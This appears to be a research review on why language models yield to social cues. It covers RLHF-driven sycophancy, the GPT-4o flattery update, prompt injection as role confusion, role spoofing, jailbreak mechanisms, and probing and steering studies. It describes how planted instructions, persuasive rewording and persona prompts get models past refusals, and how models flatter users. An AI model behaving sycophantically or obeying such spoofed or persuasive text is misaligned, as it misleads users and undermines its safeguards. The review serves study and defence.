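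A 12 per cent difference is modest and leaves plenty of variation that the base doesn't explain. The scores before finetuning complicate the result further. Neither base model showed much of one bias, the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their original finetuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the data, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive. So finetuning brought the bias out, while the base largely determined its direction. The researchers describe this as a latent bias from pretraining that appears after finetuning.

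OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so some of the apparent effect of pretraining text may have another cause. This is less of a concern for the comparison between Llama and Mistral, which have similar designs. A larger limitation for this question is that the main experiment swapped only the instruction data. It had no stage in which raters rewarded the answers they preferred, which is the main suspected cause of sycophancy.

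### How rewarding agreement produces sycophancy

The suspicion goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five chat models of the time and found that all of them adjusted their answers to suit the user. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

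Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of the human choices that Anthropic had collected for preference training. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and they used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

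The scoring model that Anthropic had trained partly on these choices had a similar weakness. It scored a sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the problem in ordinary use, because each sycophantic answer was the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

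#### From a small bias to a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training.) The process has three steps:

1. Raters choose the agreeable answer a little more often than the correction, even when the user is wrong.
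2. The scoring function r, which developers fit to those choices, therefore gives agreeable answers a slightly higher score.
3. The developers adjust the model to produce higher-scoring answers, and agreement becomes more common.

In the idealised version of the third step, the new probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

where β measures how strongly the developers push the model towards high scores. If all agreeable answers score g points more than all corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βg).

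For example, suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time before preference training, and raters prefer the agreeable answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. The score gap g is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β = 5, the odds of agreement rise from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model agrees 41 per cent of the time. With β = 10, it agrees 65 per cent of the time, even though the raters were nearly indifferent. If they had preferred the correction by the same margin, the formula would have made the model more truthful.

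The result also depends on how often the model agreed before this training. Because the training reweights answers the model already gives, a model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would rise to about 3 per cent with β = 5. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began and concluded that the earlier stages of training had probably contributed. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy.

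In practice, agreeable answers don't all receive the same score. Shapira and colleagues show that when β is small, sycophancy increases if agreeable answers score higher on average. When β is large, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. In computer experiments, they found that agreeable answers scored higher on a good share of benchmark prompts.

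The formula also suggests why refusal training might leave the effect of a social cue intact. In the invented example, the model that learned only the totals complied 60 per cent of the time after a credential and 30 per cent otherwise. If raters penalise compliance enough to divide its odds by ten in both cases, the rates fall to about 13 and 4 per cent, but the credential still multiplies the odds of compliance by 3.5. To remove that effect, raters would have to penalise compliance more heavily when the credential is present, so the training prompts would need to include such credentials.

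### How much do raters favour agreement?

More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is fairly weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user in three collections of human choices, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one:

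| Collection | More agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. On false claims about morality or relationships, the results differed between collections. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while the raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A general liking for flattery therefore doesn't fully explain the results. But even a small bias may be enough to make a model too agreeable, as the formula shows, and a model could also learn to agree too often from data in which most of the rewarded agreement was deserved.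 Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these collections, so they can't say whether this happens.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to get high scores from an automated judge, which is a language model that scores answers by written criteria. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and had Claude write criteria for each. Their instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony still rewarded answers that avoided correcting users who had the facts wrong.

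For all 20 values, training on these criteria produced more unwarranted agreement than training on criteria that favoured the opposite value. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. That effect is small, given that the researchers picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the result confirms that well-meant criteria can accidentally reward agreement.

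#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar may have happened in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

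OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Both the trial and the thumbs-up ratings measured user approval, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were the problem.

The episode shows that a single update in later training can change how sycophantic a model is. It doesn't show which change was responsible, because OpenAI also altered how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

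#### What the model can tell about the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how sycophancy in 14 models depends on what the prompt reveals about the user. They placed a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before that user's message. Unwarranted agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from almost nothing for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the added text alone can't explain the increase.

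They also compared users who seemed open to disagreement with users who didn't. Without a profile, the models gave unwarranted agreement to 34 per cent of messages from the least receptive users and 14 per cent from the most receptive. The human raters also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. People often humour someone who can't take criticism, and models may have learned to do the same from raters who rewarded it. The finding is only a correlation, but the learned-pattern explanation predicts it. Human psychology could shape a model's answers in this way, through the choices of the people who trained it, whether or not the model has anything comparable.

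This evidence shows that raters reward agreement with the user. It does not cover famous names or deadlines, and none of these studies tested whether raters also reward compliance more when a request comes with an expert's approval.

### An earlier answer as a pattern to continue

The commitment effect, the largest on average in both Wharton studies, may come from in-context learning rather than from anything models learned about people who keep their commitments. In-context learning is a model's tendency to continue a pattern shown earlier in the same conversation, with no change to its weights. If a user types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually reply in French without being asked to translate. Models acquire this tendency largely in pretraining, because documents are full of lists, forms and transcripts that keep to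 one format.

When a user asks for an insult and gets one, the exchange also sets a pattern. If the user asks for another, a second insult is the obvious continuation, and the model can produce it without wanting to be consistent.

A calculation shows how large the effect of a single example could be. Suppose that, in the conversations a model has learned from, 15 per cent of assistants are permissive and grant a request for an insult 90 per cent of the time, while the rest are strict and grant it 5 per cent of the time (the figures are again invented). With no earlier exchange, the model should expect an insult about 18 per cent of the time:

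0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.1775

Once the assistant has insulted the user, the probability that it is one of the permissive ones is, by Bayes' rule, 0.135 / 0.1775, or 76 per cent. The chance of a second insult is then 0.76 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.05, or about 70 per cent, which is nearly four times the chance of the first.

Meincke and colleagues' commitment results fit this account and a wish to be consistent equally well, and studies of opinions give conflicting hints about which is right. GPT-4o adopted a planted opinion far more often when Wang and Koch's note described that opinion as the model's own, which copying a format wouldn't explain. But GPT-4o's ratings of Putin also shifted when Cummins and colleagues supplied the essay themselves, so the model doesn't always need to have produced the earlier text to be influenced by it.

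A better experiment would vary what happens before the user asks to be called a jerk:

| Earlier in the conversation | If the model continues patterns | If the model acts as though it wants to be consistent |
|---|---|---|
| The model called the user a bozo | Compliance rises | Compliance rises |
| The user pasted in a chat where a different assistant called someone a bozo | Compliance rises by about as much | Compliance hardly changes |
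| The model agreed that playful insults are fine but didn't use one | Compliance hardly changes | Compliance rises |
| The model called the user five different names | Compliance rises further with each one | Most of the rise comes with the first |

Every condition would need a control with a neutral earlier exchange of the same length, since Jordan found that a harmless warm-up question can lower compliance. The pasted chat should also keep the real conversation's layout, or the pattern might be harder for the model to detect.

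The second and third rows are the most useful. If compliance rose only when the model itself had used or endorsed insults, that would rule out simple copying. A defender of the learned-pattern explanation could still reply that, in human writing, people who say they are willing to do something usually do it. To answer that, researchers would need to test whether the tendency also appears in situations the training text rarely describes.

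### Training the effect away

If training taught models to respond to social cues, further training might teach them to stop. A model often answers a plain question correctly and goes wrong only when the prompt contains a misleading cue, so its answers to plain questions can serve as training examples. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain question, added a cue such as the user's preference for a wrong option, and trained the model to give the recorded answer anyway.

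They tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and on four smaller Google models. On exam questions from a collection not used in the training, the trained models resisted users' wrong suggestions more often, and they did no worse when the questions contained no suggestion.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues used between 830 and 1,330 examples in which a model had refused a plain request but granted a disguised version. On one set of test prompts, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But the model also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. They had left out the usual training examples that discourage such refusals, and they expect that including them would help.

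In a second method, Irpan and colleagues trained the model to match its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, for the part of the prompt after the cue to those for the plain prompt. This reduced sycophancy about as well as the first method, training on answers, but was much less effective against jailbreaks, which still succeeded 38 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6 per cent under the first method. However, it led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

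In one of the smaller models, training on answers made the activations for the two versions of a prompt less alike, even as the answers became more alike. The model may therefore still have represented the user's opinion but stopped basing its answers on it. This result is suggestive at best, because the researchers measured similarity against the original model's activations, and almost any further training would move a model away from those.

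#### Does trainability count against psychology?

A response that a few hundred examples can remove may still have been psychological, because training changes people too. Companies teach help-desk staff to call back on a known number whoever the caller claims to be, and the success of that training doesn't mean the staff were never deferential.

The speed of the change also doesn't show whether the responsiveness is a learned pattern or human-like psychology. A fraud course rarely cuts a clerk's mistakes from 68 to 3 per cent, but an instructor can only talk to the clerk, whereas a developer adjusts the model's weights directly. If someone could adjust the connections in a clerk's brain the same way, his deference might disappear just as quickly.

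It matters more whether training against one cue also weakens the response to related cues, as it should if a single deference-like state produces all of these responses. Irpan and colleagues included some unfamiliar jailbreaks in their tests, so they did partly test whether the training generalized beyond its own examples. But they trained against sycophancy and jailbreaks separately, and their sycophancy tests used the same kind of cue as the training.

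The extra refusals of harmless requests show that the training affected more than its target. They might reflect a general wariness, like a clerk's in the week after a fraud course. Or the model might simply have learned to refuse any text that resembled the training examples.

To tell these apart, a researcher could train a model to ignore a famous expert's approval when a user asks for an insult, and then test it on different tasks. The model might become quicker to correct an expert's factual mistake, or less inclined to obey a manager in a story. If those changes appeared while its response to deadlines stayed the same, the training would probably have altered something that works like deference. The researcher would also have to check that the model still gave credentials some weight where they are good evidence. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could teach models to ignore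 too much. A model that treated a doctor's question like anyone else's would be ignoring useful information.

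## What happens inside a model when a social cue works?

When a social cue works, it changes the model's internal activity in ways that researchers can measure and sometimes reverse. The change depends on the cue. A passage's style can affect who the model treats as its author. Persuasive wording may make the model register a request as less harmful, or it may only make the model less likely to refuse.

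### Reading and changing activations

For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations, about 4,000 of them in a model with 8 billion weights. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and look for directions in that space that correspond to something meaningful, such as whether the text mentions an expert.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Suppose researchers have collected activations h for a thousand prompts that name an expert and a thousand that name a layman. They fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

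P(expert | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. If the probe also works on new prompts, the activations carry information about expertise. The model may make no use of it, though. A car's number plate can show where the owner registered it, but changing the plate won't change how the car drives.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch the answers, which they call steering. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers average the activations for prompts that present a claim with high authority, do the same for matched prompts with low authority, and subtract:

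d = μ_high − μ_low

Researchers add a multiple of the vector d to the activations for low-authority prompts and subtract it from those for high-authority prompts. They repeat the test with a random vector of the same length, because any large disturbance might change a model's answers.

Researchers can also remove a direction. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

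In two dimensions, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removing the part of h that lies along v gives (0, 4). Whatever the model had encoded along v is gone, and the rest is unchanged. If the model then stops following experts, the direction mattered to that behaviour.

### Text that sounds like the user

Labels called tags mark each part of a conversation: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and material from tools such as a web browser. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. In ordinary conversations, tags and writing style go together, so a probe trained on a model's activations could learn either. The researchers therefore wrapped each passage of web text in all five kinds of tag in turn. Because only the tags differed, the probe could learn only how tags affect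 the activations.

They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85 per cent of being the model's own reasoning. This average was 83 per cent after the researchers deleted every tag and 85 per cent after they tagged the whole conversation as the user's, so style alone had much the same effect on these activations as the tag.

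In a larger test, Ye and colleagues tagged the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The probe's probability of "user" stayed between 76 and 88 per cent in four open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. It should have fallen to nearly zero if the tags had determined the role. A plain statement about who had written a passage also raised the probe's probability for that role. In 1,000 trials with instructions planted in web pages, the model carried out 2 per cent of the instructions in the group with the lowest "user" probability and 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

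A false claim of authority may therefore work because it resembles a genuine one. A clerk who acts on a well-forged memo from his manager is wrong about who wrote it, but he needn't be unusually deferential, since he would rightly act on a genuine memo too. Similarly, if a model treats a sentence on a web page as the user's message, its ordinary training to follow users is enough to make it follow that sentence.

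This account fits prompt injection better than it fits the Wharton experiments. When a user writes that a famous AI developer has approved an insult, the sentence does come from the user, so the model has no role to confuse. The trials behind this account changed the text rather than the activations, so they show that the probe's reading predicts compliance but not that what the probe measures causes compliance.

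#### More than style

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that style only partly explains why models mistake where text came from. They gave models conversations with either misleading content or imitation formatting, and asked whether a snippet had come from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation formatting did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. They also call the earlier role probes an inconsistent tool for interpretation, and got much better results by training probes on whole made-up conversations instead of single messages. The exact percentages in the earlier study may therefore depend on how its researchers built their probes.

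Edelman and colleagues attribute the errors to training. In normal conversations, content, formatting and real tags all point to the same speaker, so a model can do well in training by relying on any of them. To illustrate this, they trained a tiny two-layer model. At first it attended mostly to the content of nearby messages. After further training against misleading content, it attended to words that named a role, but it didn't distinguish real tags from imitations.

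The researchers found something similar in a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B. Training it to resist misleading content helped only slightly with imitation formatting, and training it to resist imitation formatting didn't help with misleading content at all. The strict learned-pattern explanation predicts such narrow improvements. Still, the task was to identify who had written something, and training against one form of flattery or pressure might generalise better.

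### Sounding like an expert and having the title

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested a cue closer to Cialdini's authority principle. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions, each with a note saying which answer a certain person thought was right. On one set of medical questions, a wrong suggestion lowered a small DeepSeek model's accuracy by 2 percentage points when it was attributed to a first-year medical student and by 36 points when it was attributed to a board-certified physician.

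To find out why models accept wrong answers from people with expert titles, Mammen and colleagues used prompts that contained no titles. Every prompt gave a correct answer to a question, some in the style of an expert and others in the style of a beginner. They computed the difference between the models' average activations for the two styles. When they subtracted this direction from the models' activations, the models became less likely to accept wrong answers from a person with an expert's title.

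A direction based on writing style shouldn't have this effect if the model had only a separate learned association for each title. The result suggests that sounding like an expert and having an expert's title share some internal representation, which is evidence against the strict learned-pattern explanation. But it doesn't show that the model defers to expertise, because a reader who only weighs a title as evidence must also recognize it. The expert answers were also more formal and confident, so the direction may partly represent those qualities. Subtracting a direction for formality alone would help test this.

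#### Sources and users

If a model had one general state that works like deference, removing it should make the model less deferential to everyone. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared two ways of endorsing the same wrong answer to a trivia question. In one, a note attributed the answer to a verified source. In the other, the user claimed to be an expert and said he was pretty sure of the answer. The verified-source note overturned 45 to 88 per cent of correct answers in seven of the eight models tested.

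The researchers computed one direction for the source's endorsement and another for the user's, then removed each in turn. The table shows the change in how often three open models went along with the wrong answer, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Answer from a "verified source" | Answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
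| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction barely reduced compliance with a source, so these models don't seem to rely on a single state of deference. But in OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction lowered compliance with users at least as much as removing the user direction did. Removing a direction for the assistant persona had little effect in any of the three models.

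The source and user directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Kumar and Chopra suggest that a large shared part encodes that somebody has endorsed an answer, while a small remainder encodes who. In another test, which supports the idea of a shared part, they computed a direction from source endorsements on trivia questions and added it during long conversations in which a user kept repeating a false claim. GPT-OSS then gave in to the user in 91 per cent of conversations instead of 39, and Qwen3.5 in 63 per cent instead of 45. These are the largest increases from several settings, so they probably overstate the typical effect. The increases in two OLMo models could be due to chance.

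The two results are hard to reconcile. If the part the two directions share were necessary for compliance, removing either direction should have reduced both kinds of compliance by similar amounts. Perhaps strengthening the shared part is enough to make a model comply, even though the model normally relies on something more specific. The results fit neither a single general tendency to defer nor a set of entirely separate links.

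These findings don't rule out the explanation that models treat social cues as evidence. A verified source is usually more reliable than a stranger who says he's an expert, and models also complied more when the source sounded more authoritative. A model could have learned, for good reason, to weigh the source separately from the claim of expertise, and then given the source far too much weight.

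### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The authority experiments tested whether models accept false answers. For requests that a model would normally refuse, a cue might change how harmful the model represents the request to be, or it might only make a refusal less likely without changing that representation.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that these can come apart in three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They read the activations at two points: at the last token of the user's request, and at the end of the formatting that follows it, just before the model answers. At the first point, harmful requests tended to group together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the second, requests grouped mainly by whether it refused. The researchers scored the harm signal as

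s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

and averaged it over the layers. Here μ is the average activation for each kind of request, so a positive score means that the request looks more like the harmful ones.

They tested causation with a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. They asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Steering along the harm direction moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which sounds like a refusal. The harm direction therefore affected the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly affected its reply.

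Zhao and colleagues then scored persuasive versions of harmful requests that the models had granted. The harm score was still positive for 42 per cent of them in Llama 2, 65 per cent in Llama 3 and 75 per cent in Qwen2. By this measure, some of the prompts led the model to assess the request as harmless, while others avoided a refusal even though the model still assessed the request as harmful. Prompts that ended in a computer-generated string of characters with no persuasive meaning scored positive in at least 91 per cent of cases. Persuasion thus seems to change the model's assessment of harm more often than these strings do.

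The comparison can't show which part of a persuasive prompt was responsible. The persuasive prompts reworded the whole request, so they may have looked less harmful because of what they asked for rather than because of a social cue. The dividing line at zero is also a convenient choice, and a different line would change the percentages.

If a cue such as a famous developer's assurance lowers the harm score, the evidence explanation is a natural candidate. If the model refuses less often while the score stays the same, it resembles a clerk who knowingly breaks a rule under pressure. The learned-pattern explanation also predicts this result, since a cue might simply make the words of a refusal less likely. The evidence explanation can account for some of these cases too, just as a pharmacist can answer a doctor's question while still knowing that the drug is dangerous. It can't account for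 the effect of flattery this way, because flattery doesn't make the user any more entitled to an answer.

Researchers could measure both the harm score and the refusal signal for the Wharton insult request. If praising the model instead of humans weakened the refusal signal but left the harm score unchanged, flattery would be working without changing the model's assessment of the request. That would count against the evidence explanation for that cue, but it wouldn't distinguish a wish to please from a learned association.

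Later training can also change one signal without the other. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to comply with new ones, but the models' harm scores hardly changed. A developer who saw only the model's answers might conclude that it no longer recognised harm.

### Following persuasion through a conversation

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) used probes to locate the moment when someone gives in. The probed model, Llama-3.2-3B, only read transcripts of attempts to persuade others, who were either people deciding whether to give to charity or characters played by GPT models. The researchers trained the probes on about 100 artificial dialogues of each type, such as successful and unsuccessful attempts.

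In the charity conversations, which averaged 20 turns, the persuasion probe was most accurate around turns 8 to 12, which is when people usually said whether they would donate. In the artificial conversations, it was most accurate in the last turn or two, when the characters decided. In one failed persuasion attempt, the probe's estimate of success fell sharply when the person said no, but rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day. Another probe's estimate of agreeableness dropped when someone merely asked a clarifying question.

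Llama's activations contain information about whether a speaker is yielding to persuasion, but it is mixed with signs of politeness. Jaipersaud and colleagues did not test whether a similar signal appears when a model itself yields. A person can recognise that a friend is falling for a sales pitch without being tempted to buy, and a model may likewise represent persuasion in others without having a corresponding state itself.

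Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied models that changed their answers when a prompt argued for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. They reran the persuasive prompt, each time replacing one component's output with its output from a prompt that had a neutral sentence instead of the argument. Most replacements made almost no difference, but those in a few attention heads, which select earlier tokens and pass on information from them, restored much of the probability of the right answer.

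Some attention heads copied whichever option they attended to. Other heads, in earlier layers, picked up keywords in the persuasive passage and shifted the copying heads' attention to the wrong option. The copied option changed abruptly, without a gradual loss of certainty. Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism in four families of open models.

This looks more like a learned pattern than like a person weighing an argument, although a simple circuit doesn't by itself rule out a psychological description. The keywords matter more than the circuit's simplicity, because the one in the paper's illustration is "Nigeria", the wrong answer itself. If most of the keywords are like this, the circuit may respond to the mention of an answer rather than to the argument for it. Testing a control passage that mentions the wrong answer without recommending it would help settle this. The circuit may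 also be specific to questions where the model picks one of four letters, so the finding may not extend to cues such as insults, which involve no such choice.

### From a direction to a motive

A direction in a model's activations can track a social cue without controlling the model's response to it. Kumar and Chopra found a direction in Gemma-4 that registers whether somebody has endorsed an answer, but removing it lowered compliance with a wrong source only from 58.7 to 55.8 per cent. A researcher who had used only a probe might have mistaken this direction for the cause of the compliance.

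A direction can control behaviour without being a motive. A clerk who wants his manager's approval will look for another way to earn it if the first one fails, and will give it up if something matters more to him. A direction that makes one wrong answer more likely doesn't show that kind of flexibility. Better evidence would be a direction, found using trivia questions, that also made a model less likely to correct an expert's mistakes and more likely to comply when an expert asked for an insult. Researchers would then have to check that it didn't simply make the model agree with everything.

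It is also unclear how far the findings apply to the most capable models. Outside researchers can read activations only in models whose weights are public, and most of the models in these studies have between 3 and 32 billion weights. With closed models such as GPT-5.4, outside researchers can compare answers but can't test what produced them. Companies can look inside their own models, and some already do for security. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic uses probes to detect planted instructions in Claude Opus 5.

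## Does the psychology belong to the character the model plays?

Some researchers think a chatbot's network predicts the speech of a character whom people can flatter or pressure. A novelist can similarly write a clerk who gives in to flattery, although nobody has flattered the novelist. On this view, the learned-pattern and human-like psychology explanations are both partly right, because training supplies the character and the character's psychology explains the answer. There is good evidence that models represent characters and emotions in ways that affect what they do, but nobody has yet shown that Cialdini's cues work through these representations.

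### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing chatbots as playing characters to counter anthropomorphism, ascribing human traits to things that may lack them. A simple chatbot begins with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is what someone who fits that description would say. The user's messages can add to or override this description, leading the chatbot to play a different character. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it loved him. Training text contains many love stories, so the chatbot could play a rejected lover.

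Unlike an actor, a language model may not have a part fixed in advance. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with ChatGPT, asking it to think of an object, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, ChatGPT will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model doesn't choose a single character either, but keeps open a range of characters who fit the conversation so far.

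A social cue could therefore raise compliance by making a character more willing, or by changing which characters fit the conversation:

P(comply | cue) = Σ P(c | cue) × P(comply | c, cue)

The sum runs over every character c the model might play. Suppose that without a cue the model plays a strict assistant 60 per cent of the time and an easy-going one 40 per cent, and that they grant a request for an insult 10 and 70 per cent of the time (the figures are invented). The overall rate is 34 per cent. Two quite different changes would raise it to 58 per cent:

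- The strict assistant becomes more willing and complies half the time: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58.
- Both assistants stay as they were, but the model plays the easy-going one 80 per cent of the time: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58.

A cue might make the strict assistant character more willing to comply, or it might make the model switch to playing an easy-going one. The cue has persuaded a character only in the first case. The two cases can't be distinguished by compliance rates alone.

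Shanahan and colleagues deny that the network behind the characters has beliefs or wishes of its own, describing it as "role-play all the way down". They take no position on whether the network contains explicit representations of characters. They were writing about pretrained models and say it is unclear how far their account holds after preference training.

### The persona selection model

Three Anthropic researchers have applied the idea to fully trained assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, claim no originality for it, but they state it more exactly. They use "the Assistant" for the character and keep it distinct from the network that produces its words. Their argument has four steps:

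1. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, because predicting what people write requires a good guess at what they believe and want.
2. Later training serves as evidence about the Assistant. Each rewarded answer makes the characters who would give that answer more probable and the others less so.
3. This leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the conversation narrows further.
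4. What the system does depends largely on what the model predicts the Assistant would do.

These steps don't cover persuasion, so to explain the Wharton results we must also assume that the Assistant responds to rank, praise and favours because the characters it draws on do. This is the least secure step, because human writing also contains incorruptible officials and people who see through compliments, and developers may have steered the Assistant towards them.

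The best evidence for the second step comes from experiments in which narrow training had broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user began to express a wish to harm people. Training on nearly the same answers didn't have this effect when the user in the prompts asked for insecure code. A programmer who secretly sabotages customers is probably malicious, unlike one who writes a faulty program on request. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training data included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

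These results count against the strict learned-pattern explanation in these cases, because narrow links between particular prompts and particular answers would not produce them. They don't show that every response generalises so broadly. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, for example, training a model to resist misleading content helped very little against imitation formatting.

*The persona selection model* also accounts for jailbreaks that fill a prompt with examples of an assistant granting forbidden requests. Each example is evidence that this Assistant grants such requests. The commitment effect in the Wharton study could arise in the same way, with a single earlier insult as the evidence.

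### Measuring the distance from the default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for the model's ordinary answers and subtracted the average for the roles. Reviewers and consultants lie near the end of the resulting direction for ordinary answers, while bards and ghosts lie near the other end.

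Steering a model away from the Assistant end of the direction made it take on roles more completely. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering two pretrained models towards the Assistant end made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with supportive work, such as a therapist's. This fits the claim that the Assistant draws on characters from human text.

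To see how far conversations move a model from its default, Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near their default when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. So the model's position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just said, and less on something like a mood that builds up, although what a user says also depends on the conversation so far.

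The researchers then held the models in place by setting a minimum, τ, for how far the activations h could fall along the axis v (scaled to length 1):

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If h·v is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3v and raises the value to 5. If h·v is already 7, nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues tested the minimum on 1,100 prompts that told the model to be someone likely to grant a harmful request. Such prompts had produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions alone. In Qwen and Llama, the minimum cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

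A model gave more harmful answers when playing a demon than when playing an angel, even though both roles took it about equally far from its default character. Distance from the default therefore isn't the only thing that affects how harmful the answers are.

These jailbreaks told the model to be somebody else. Flattery and famous names don't do that, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether they move a model along the axis. Kumar and Chopra found that removing a direction for the assistant persona barely changed how often their models accepted wrong answers, so some of these cues may not. A model may defer to an expert while staying in its default character, the Assistant, because that character is deferential.

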